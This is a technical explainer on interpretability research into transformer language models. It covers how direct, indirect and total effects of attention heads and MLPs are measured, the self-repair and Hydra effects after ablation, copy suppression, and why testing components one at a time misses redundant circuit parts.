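A direct reading can also overstate a component's contribution, as it does with A. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a head in the first layer of a four-layer transformer whose output later components largely erase. Applying the unembedding to the head's output still measures the original output, even though little of it remains in the final stream. The components that erase it get readings of the opposite sign, which could suggest that they work against the answer when they are only removing old information.

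In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this gap. They suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, and that the gap may also come partly from mixing activations from two prompts or from keeping the normalisation fixed.

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues put the clean output of head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, into a corrupted run, it restored 2.575 logits, more than any other head's did. Corrupting the same head in a clean run removed only 0.294 logits, which ranked it twelfth. Wang and colleagues ablated all three of the model's name movers together, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. So a low total effect may show only that the rest of the model can produce nearly the same output without the component.

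### Separating the routes

The simplest way to separate the effects is to swap outputs at the end of the run. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, define all three effects of a head this way:

| Effect | While the later layers run | At the very end of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Replace the head's output | Change nothing |
| Direct | Keep the original output | Subtract the original output and add the replacement |
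| Indirect | Replace the head's output | Subtract the replacement and add the original output |

In the third case the later layers respond to the ablation, but the final sum still contains what the head originally wrote.

To find out which later component carries an indirect effect, researchers freeze other parts of the model at their normal values. Wang and colleagues call their version path patching. To measure the route from one head to a later head's query, they

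1. run the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, and store the outputs from both;
2. run the original prompt again with the sending head's output from the other prompt, and freeze every other attention head at its original output;
3. record the query that the receiving head would now compute;
4. run the original prompt once more, insert only the recorded query, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

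Freezing the heads in step 2 blocks any route through a third head. But Wang and colleagues let the MLPs and the normalisation respond, so their "direct" effect includes routes through MLPs, which McGrath and colleagues' definition excludes. If B is a head and C is an MLP in the worked example, ablating A with only the heads frozen removes A's 2.0 and C's −1.4 but leaves B's 1.0 in place, so the logit drops by 0.6. The "direct" effect computed with the unembedding is 2.0.

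Lieberum and colleagues isolate a single connection with a subtraction. The input to each component is the sum of earlier outputs, so to change only what component B receives from component A, they replace B's input *x* with

*x* − A(original prompt) + A(other prompt)

Every other component still receives A's original output.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the idea to any set of routes. In a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that each add to the stream, the output is

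*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* appears four times, once for each route through the network. To test whether *f*₁ uses the output of *f*₀, a researcher can replace only the first *x* with a different input and check whether the result changes. The number of routes doubles with each added layer function. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which makes about 16.8 million routes even without separating heads or token positions. Nobody can test them all, so path patching is better suited to checking a specific hypothesis than to an open search.

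Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to check the standard account of how induction heads find the token they copy. In this account, an earlier head labels each token with the one before it, and the induction head looks for the matching label. They tested the account in a two-layer, attention-only model. When only the routes in this account carried the original text, they explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%. The account describes a real mechanism, but more than half of the effect depended on routes outside even the extended version.

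*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) freezes a changing selection of later components, which it calls witnesses after an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise, so Suzy's throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle would not have broken without her throw. In GPT-2 small, ordinary noising gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and their backup heads 0.74. Averaged over many sets of ablated heads and witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

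But freezing more heads can make the results worse. When the same researchers froze every eligible later head, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B scored worse on all three measures. In Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits became more specific to the task but did worse on the other two. A likely reason is that freezing all later heads also blocks the routes through which early heads contribute to the task. The measured effect is then close to a direct effect, which misses those contributions.

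### The Hydra experiment

Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in one small model on one task. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues showed that the problem was more general by comparing direct and total effects throughout a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and cut each statement off before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured how each attention layer and each MLP layer affected the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

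They had expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, since removing a layer deletes its contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, total effects were smaller, and the two measures correlated poorly except near the end of the model.

To find out where the difference came from, they took each prompt and each layer in turn and did the following:

1. Run the intact model and read the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer through the unembedding.
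2. Replace the chosen layer's output at the last token with its output on a different prompt, and let the rest of the model respond.
3. Read all the direct effects again.
4. Repeat with 15 replacement prompts in all, and average the results.

With 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP, this comes to about 1.16 million ablated runs. The repetition was necessary because single replacements gave widely varying results, though on average the ablated layer's own direct effect fell to about zero, as it should.

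When they ablated an attention layer with a large direct effect, one later attention layer typically contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Many later MLP layers, which lowered the answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues add up all these changes to get the compensation for an ablation. For attention layer *m* in a model with *L* layers,

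compensation = Σ ΔDE(attention layer *l*), for *l* from *m* + 1 to *L*, + Σ ΔDE(MLP layer *l*), for *l* from *m* to *L*

where ΔDE is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run. The second sum starts at *m* because a layer's MLP comes after its attention. When they ablate an MLP, both sums start at *m* + 1.

In the worked example, ablating A changes B's direct effect by −1.0 and C's by +1.4. These changes add up to a compensation of 0.4, so the total effect is A's direct effect minus the compensation, or 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. This relation always holds when the normalisation is fixed, because any change in the logits must come through some component's direct effect. Compensation is therefore the indirect effect with its sign reversed, and the formula shows which layers it came from.

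Like component E, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The last layers had only direct effects, since little comes after them. For the layers in between, ablating a layer led to more compensation on prompts where that layer's direct effect was larger. This relation was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

The 92% figure measures how well the direct effect predicted the compensation, not how much of the loss the model recovered. The slope of the line is the amount the compensation grew for each extra logit of direct effect, and it was below one at every layer after layer 13. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. Ablating a middle layer that contributed 2.0 logits would typically lower the final logit by about 0.6.

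Later attention heads taking over explains only part of the compensation. For earlier layers, much of it came from later attention. By layer 22, the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that reduced the logit less than they had before the ablation.

Compensation by later layers can change how a sweep ranks components. Suppose one layer contributes 3.0 logits and later layers restore 70% of that when it is ablated, while another contributes 1.0 and gets no compensation. Their total effects are 0.9 and 1.0, so the layer that contributes three times as much ranks lower. McGrath and colleagues raise this as a problem for automated searches that choose what to ablate by total effect. They add that compensation is usually incomplete, so these searches can still detect some effect.

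The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and it treats whole layers as units, so it can't show which heads respond. It also measures only one token's logit. The later attention layer may replace just the missing push towards that token, or it may also replace information that other components need. McGrath and colleagues say that only ablations of several layers at once could distinguish these possibilities. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, caused the backup heads in GPT-2. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, and dropout can't be the whole explanation if the same thing happens without it.

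### A head with a mainly direct effect

Some components don't depend on later layers in this way. Gould and colleagues studied successor heads, which turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

To identify these heads, they pass a token through the embedding and the first MLP, then through the head alone, and then straight to the unembedding, skipping all later layers. For the token "Monday", a head passes the test if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of the tokens in their set of numbers, days, months and letters. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head is head 0 of layer 12, about halfway through the model, and its score is eight times that of the runner-up.

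To see what this head does in ordinary text, they sampled 128 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and found the places where ablating the head made the model's predictions worse. Then they calculated how much of this damage fell on places where the next token was the successor of one the head attended to:

| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
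| Total | 27% | 30% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |

The head therefore helps with succession mainly through what it writes to the output, and this result changes little with the choice of ablation. On each of 64 prompts with numbered lists, it had the largest direct effect of any head on the right token. For this behaviour, reading the head's output through the unembedding gives a roughly correct estimate of its effect.

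The percentages are shares of the damage, so they don't show how large the direct and indirect effects are relative to each other. They also depend on the behaviour. Gould and colleagues separately counted places where the head favours a token that comes later in the sequence than one it attends to but isn't the next one, such as "third" after "first". These places accounted for 10% to 12% of the damage under resampled direct ablation and in all the total and indirect measurements. So a head's effect on one behaviour can be mostly direct while later layers carry a larger share of its effect on another.

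## Why do later layers make up for what was removed?

After an ablation, each later layer computes the same function as before on a different input, and nothing in the language model detects that a component was removed. To explain compensation, researchers therefore look for functions that happen to add more, or subtract less, when an earlier contribution is missing. They have found several but disagree about whether any should count as a reaction to damage.

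### How much comes back on ordinary text

The first evidence of compensation came from narrow sets of prompts, such as IOI sentences and the factual statements in the Hydra experiment. Rushing and Nanda measured it for single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. This is the compensation that McGrath and colleagues calculated, plus any change due to the final normalisation. If the head was contributing positively and the result is negative, later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair.

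"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" replaced each attention head's output in Pythia-1B with the head's output on unrelated text, over a million tokens of the Pile, and did the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the paper averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers, the components after the head made up for the lost effect, though usually only in part.

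Self-repair also varied widely from token to token. For the same head, later changes sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without it. For head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how far the logit would fall after ablation. So the regular pattern that McGrath and colleagues found in some whole layers doesn't hold for every head.

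Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In this model, each layer's attention and MLP work in parallel on the same input, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads, only the final normalisation.

### Normalisation enlarges what is left

Before the unembedding, the model divides the final stream by its size, *S*. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, *S*′, which enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else comes after the head,

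logit after ablation = (*S*/*S*′) × (original logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit from both sides gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda use:

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE

Take a ratio of 1.02, an original logit of 15 and a lost direct effect of 0.5:

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

The self-repair is −0.21 − (−0.5) = 0.29, which is 58% of the 0.5 loss. A 2% change in the size of the stream restored that much, even though no other component changed its output.

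In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda checked the ratio for one last-layer head on the tokens where that head mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of them with resampling, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing, which changes the size of the stream most. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been adding to that logit. This is another reason to distrust zero ablation, and Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding it or holding the normalisation fixed.

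The effect is smaller when the measure is a logit difference. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the difference between two logits grows only by that factor. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average IOI logit difference of 3.56.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They calculated the restored share for each token, counted negative shares as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%, and averaged them. Without these limits, a few tokens with tiny direct effects produced absurd averages. They warn that the figure is only a rough indication. It could partly mean that normalisation restores the whole loss on 30% of tokens, rather than 30% of the loss on every token.

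### Neurons that subtract less

In the previous section's worked example, ablating component A also removed component C's subtraction. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure". McGrath and colleagues had earlier seen this in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible.

In one experiment, researchers ablated a head near the end of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which the final MLP layer compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron that contributed most to this compensation. Typically, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the neuron's negative contribution.

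A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In more than 40% of cases in Llama-7B, at least one of the 11,008 neurons in the final layer restored 10% or more of the ablated head's direct effect by itself. However, different neurons compensate on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the final layer also changed slightly, some up and some down, and these changes mostly cancelled. So the compensating neurons found on one set of prompts may not be the same on another.

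### A head that lowers what earlier layers predict

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small does something similar with attention. Wang and colleagues had called it a negative name mover because it lowers the correct name's logit on IOI. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that it does this to almost any word. If earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict a second "love", and head 10.7 lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

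The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it lowers most. When the stream encodes a prediction of some token, the head's attention score is highest for that token in 95.7% of cases. McDougall and colleagues also ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

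This explains part of the compensation on IOI. The name movers add "Mary" to the stream, and head 10.7 responds by attending to "Mary" and lowering it. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the stream predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head attends to it less and subtracts less. To measure the share of self-repair this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and recorded how each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed:

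share of head *c* = (contribution of *c* after − contribution of *c* before) ÷ (the same change summed over all later heads)

Head 10.7 and the other negative name mover, 11.10, accounted for 39% together.

The backup heads work differently:

| | While the name movers predict "Mary" | What attending to "Mary" does | After the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to it more | Lowers its logit | Attend to it less and subtract less |
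| Backup heads | Attend to it less | Raises its logit | Attend to it more and add more |

Both changes raise the logit difference. But when McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that the unembedding would turn into "Mary", most backup heads hardly changed, so something else in that output must suppress them.

The two negative heads can also compensate for each other. Without head 10.7 to subtract from the prediction, a stronger prediction reaches head 11.10, which then subtracts more. Compensation can therefore preserve the suppression of an answer as well as support for it.

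### The mix differs between models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put these mechanisms into one account. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI prompts and split the result exactly:

loss in logit difference = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − change in normalisation

"Suppression released" is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract after ablation. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair: 0.32 from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response and 0.14 from normalisation. Released suppression soon reaches its limit, because the suppressing heads subtracted only 0.41 logits before the ablation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice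 as large as the released suppression.

They also ablated retrieval heads in six Pythia models, choosing how many so that the contribution removed was roughly the same in each:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Suppression released | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Loss that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
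| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

A negative loss means the model did slightly better after the ablation. The three smaller models made up for everything the ablation removed, but in different ways. Released suppression accounted for most of the compensation in the 410M model, while in the 1B model a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from backup heads. The three larger models made up for only a third to a half of the removed contribution. No single mechanism explains self-repair, even within one family of models trained on the same data.

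Backup heads in the larger models can be active even when the net response is small. In the 12B model, other heads restored only 0.07 logits net, but the loss grew by 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads at their normal outputs. The changes in different heads may partly cancel, though the team hasn't tested this.

### Why would training produce these components?

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves because training favours it. They began to doubt this when they found that normalisation does some of the repair, since it would do so whether or not training favoured repair. They suggest that much of the rest may also be a by-product of how the model normally works.

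One candidate explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the final prediction at every layer and that many components reduce the error remaining in it. For example, several heads may be able to copy the name in an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt. The earliest one copies it, which leaves little error for the later ones to reduce. If a researcher ablates the earliest head, the error is still there when the stream reaches the later heads, and one of them can reduce it without having a special role as a backup.

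Some evidence fits this explanation. Researchers can often read a rough version of the final prediction from the residual stream partway through a model. The backup heads of the IOI circuit sometimes copy names on ordinary text with no ablation at all. They also copy names when Rushing and Nanda give them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. Some heads also respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium to that head's input, its direct effect fell, and it fell further the more they added.

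Other evidence doesn't fit this hypothesis. Some heads increase their direct effect when they receive their own output. Induction heads, and the earlier heads they depend on, don't seem to have backups, though Rushing and Nanda observed this only informally. Circuits such as the one for IOI also contain heads that prepare information for specific later heads, which is more like a fixed sequence of steps than repeated correction of a draft. The hypothesis may hold only for simple jobs that many heads can do.

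Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers correct each other even without ablation. They compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two tend to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite, and 0 unrelated). Layers further apart don't show this opposition. The pattern develops during training, and in OLMo 7B it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

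Patrawala and colleagues then varied how much of a layer's output reached the next layer in Llama 3.1 8B. The next layer's opposition to that output grew nearly in proportion to the amount it received. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in the earlier layers. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, which can draw on more context, removes the wrong ones, but they didn't test this directly. GPT-2 doesn't show this opposition, yet its later components still compensate for missing heads, so self-repair doesn't depend on it.

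A model also doesn't need to be trained on damage to cope with it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on correct number sequences, and the models could often still predict the next number after some earlier ones were corrupted. Recovery from corrupted input may work differently from recovery after an ablation, but the result shows that a kind of robustness can appear without training for it. Copy suppression provides similar evidence, since McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of it in Pythia models trained without dropout. They suggest that copy suppression heads may form because they keep the model from being overconfident or from copying words too readily, either of which would help on ordinary text.

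### An opposition that is there all along

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating components already push against the signal in the intact model, and that ablation reveals this opposition rather than switching it on. They argue that earlier experiments couldn't distinguish these two explanations, because an ablation gives only one measurement with the component and one without it. They therefore changed the signal in steps to see how the response develops in between.

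One study tested whether four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The measure was the average logit of words for the right verdict minus that of words for the wrong one. In each model, giving a core of one or two neurons the values they have on the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the effect.

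Let *a*(*x*) be a core neuron's value on a statement and *a*(*x*′) its value on the partner. With *m* for the midpoint of the two values and Δ for *a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*), Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2) × Δ

The dose, λ, sets the neuron's value. At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. At λ = 0 its value is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

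Next they needed later components that might respond. They searched the weights for neurons, and for parts of heads and MLPs, whose output raises or lowers words such as "true", "false" or "wrong". They call each of these a direction, and 81 of them come after a core neuron. To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how much of the verdict disappeared. Their law is that this contribution, *E*, follows a straight line:

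*E*(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. A direction with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and so contributes less when the signal is gone. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens.

One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The line puts its contribution at −2.95 logits in the intact model, −1.79 at a dose of 0, and −0.63 after a full swap. Removing the core's signal therefore raises the contribution by 1.16 logits. An ablation study would record this as compensation, but the neuron still pushes against the right verdict in all three cases, only less strongly as the contribution rises.

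Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Slopes tended to be steeper for directions whose input weights lined up better with the core's output, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The same weights predict a direction's effect in the intact model about as well, so the relationship isn't specific to the slope. It does suggest that the dependence comes from training rather than from the experiment. The versions of the four models from before instruction tuning responded in much the same way.

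An ordinary ablation also sets the core neuron to some value, so it is also a dose, but one that the researcher hasn't chosen. Setting a neuron to *v* gives

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) ÷ Δ

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which is far beyond a full swap, and +4 on the false one, which strengthens its normal signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the statements are balanced, but individual pairs can still get large doses. Resampling from a statement with the same verdict changes almost nothing, while resampling from one with the opposite verdict amounts to a swap.

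Ahmad and colleagues think this could explain why self-repair looks so noisy, because a fixed response to a randomly varying dose would vary too. The argument is plausible, but they haven't repeated the measurements on ordinary text, where most tokens have no natural partner from which to calculate a dose.

### Why 30% and 4.5% can both be right

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether normalisation could produce the responses they saw. In the three models they checked, it explained at most 4.5% of the change in a direction's contribution, and at most 0.6% at doses no stronger than a full swap. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, which measures something different.

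Rushing and Nanda measured how much of a head's lost contribution returns to the correct token's logit. Normalisation multiplies that whole logit, so a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15. Ahmad and colleagues measured the change in one later neuron's contribution, and normalisation multiplies only that contribution. If the Qwen neuron contributes −2.95, a ratio of 1.02 changes this by −0.06, which is small and in the wrong direction. Rescaling also can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one, but many counterweights changed sign at strong enough doses.

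The interventions also affect the size of the stream differently. Removing an output usually shrinks the stream, but swapping in another value needn't, and at strong doses the stream can grow. On true statements in Qwen, the ratio fell to 0.89 at the strongest dose. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters when researchers delete a component, and say that deletion experiments still need to control for it.

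In Gupta and colleagues' Pythia experiments, which used deletion but measured logit difference, normalisation restored between 1% and 15% of the removed contribution. How much normalisation matters therefore depends heavily on the intervention and the measure.

### A threshold or a line?

Weakening the signal in steps should distinguish the two views. If a component switches on once the signal is weak enough, its contribution should stay level at first and then jump or rise steeply. If it always opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, its contribution should change by the same amount with each equal step.

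Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them on new runs at +½ and −½. At these new doses, the lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a direction's contribution varied. An abrupt switch would not usually produce this result, so it is good evidence for a graded response.

It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lie between the old ones and any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth, so the responses do bend slightly. The count of 68 out of 81 doesn't establish a straight line either, because it includes every direction with a reliable slope, and a component that switched on somewhere between +1 and −1 would also have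 a reliable slope.

Each point on these lines is also a mean over several hundred pairs of statements, so the line could rise smoothly even if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the response changes gradually with dose on individual prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on IOI in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already identified the circuit's heads. They dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured the circuit's ten heads in the next two layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the three heads that didn't follow the law, two hardly responded. The third, 11.10, had a curved response that became straight when they also controlled 10.7, which suggests that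 11.10 depends on the name movers mostly through 10.7.

These results fit head 10.7 well, since everyone agrees that it pushes against the right name in the intact model. They are harder to interpret for the backup heads, because a negative slope means only that a head's contribution rises as the name movers' signal falls. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads had no large negative effect before the ablation. If such a head has an own value of +0.1 and a slope of −0.1, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.1 when the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues would call this the release of a standing opposition, and others would call it a backup that gradually becomes active. Both descriptions fit the same measurements, so for these heads much of the disagreement is about wording.

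In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads while every other component still received it. The copy-suppression heads subtracted less, as they had after a full ablation. The backup heads showed almost no response, or a slightly negative one, although they had clearly responded to the full ablation. So at least in these models, backup heads seem to respond to changes that the ablation causes elsewhere in the network, not to the missing output itself. This is compatible with a graded response, but it rules out the idea that each backup head directly opposes the heads it replaces.

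Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge limits to the dose law. Outside IOI, they tested it on only one task, true-or-false verdicts, at one token position. The law holds only while the core stays within its natural range. Beyond a full swap, the responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 directions still follow their lines. Zero ablation often pushes the core past that point. They also chose directions by which words each one promotes or suppresses, so they could have missed components that compensate in other ways.

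They also don't rule out true switches, which are components that don't depend on the core at all in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Such a component would contradict their account. Gong and colleagues argue that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish these dormant backups from components unrelated to the task.

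## Why does testing components one at a time find too few?

Suppose that component P adds 3.0 to the logit difference. A later component, Q, adds nothing while P is working but adds 2.7 once P is gone. Ablating them has these effects:

| Ablated | Logit difference lost |
|---|---|
| P | 0.3 |
| Q | 0 |
| P and Q | 3.0 |

A researcher who keeps only components with an individual ablation effect above 0.5 will discard both P and Q, although together they account for the whole 3.0. Measuring direct effects through the unembedding would find P, which writes 3.0 to the output, but would miss Q, which writes nothing in the intact model.

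The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

interaction(P, Q) = effect(P and Q) − effect(P) − effect(Q) = 3.0 − 0.3 − 0 = 2.7

The interaction is also the amount by which one component's score changes once the other is ablated. Ablating P first raises Q's score from 0 to 2.7, and ablating Q first raises P's score from 0.3 to 3.0. The separate scores add up to less than the joint loss when the interaction is positive, and to more when it is negative, because they then count some of the same loss twice.

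### Groups of three or more

The definition extends to larger groups by inclusion and exclusion. For three components, take the joint effect, subtract the effect of each pair and add back the effect of each single component:

interaction(P, Q, R) = effect(PQR) − effect(PQ) − effect(PR) − effect(QR) + effect(P) + effect(Q) + effect(R)

Suppose any one of three components is enough to supply the full 3.0. Ablating one or two of them has no effect, and ablating all three removes the full 3.0. Every pair therefore has an interaction of zero and the whole 3.0 is a three-way interaction, so testing every pair would find none of the components.

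The joint effect of a set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus the interactions within every pair, triple and larger group. Testing components one at a time measures none of these interactions. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 components, which form about 67 million groups of two or more.

Better scores for single components can't always solve this. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact model, but only the backup matters after another component is removed. Their proof shows only that such a case is possible, and real backups may leave some trace. On IOI, the best intact-model score they tried separated the known backup heads from other heads with an accuracy of 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

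### OR and AND arrangements

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits with three simple arrangements. In an OR gate, a later component works if at least one of its inputs is present. In an AND gate it needs all of them, and in an ADDER gate the inputs' contributions add up. The table shows what happens when inputs A and B together supply 3.0 under each arrangement:

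| Arrangement | Noising one input loses | Noising both loses | Interaction | Denoising one input restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 3.0 | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| AND | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) conclude that noising finds every component of an AND circuit in the first pass, while denoising does the same for an OR circuit.

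Most automatic searches use noising, so they tend to miss OR inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that estimate every connection's effect from gradients in the intact model find none of them. A greedy search, which deletes connections one by one, finds some. It deletes the first OR input it tests because doing so changes nothing, then keeps the second because that input has become necessary. Which input it keeps depends on the order of testing. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the variation between runs of the same method to this kind of incompleteness.

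The usual goal of finding a small circuit makes this worse. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate, so leaving out a backup makes the circuit smaller without lowering its score. Someone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to remove a different set, which at its smallest contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate.

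Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising searches. They classify connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. If one search is stricter than the other, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

Denoising wouldn't find Q from the opening example, however. It restores Q's output from the clean run, where P is working and Q's output is therefore zero. The two inputs to an ordinary OR gate are active in the clean run, but a dormant backup is not, so both methods can miss it.

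### The IOI circuit

The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small contains AND-like chains as well as redundant heads, and researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other. Wang and colleagues found most of it by working backwards from the output. They looked first for heads with a direct effect on the logits, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on. The circuit has seven classes of heads, shown here with their roles in the Mary-and-John prompt:

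| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repeat using the previous token heads' marks |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring this signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
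| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
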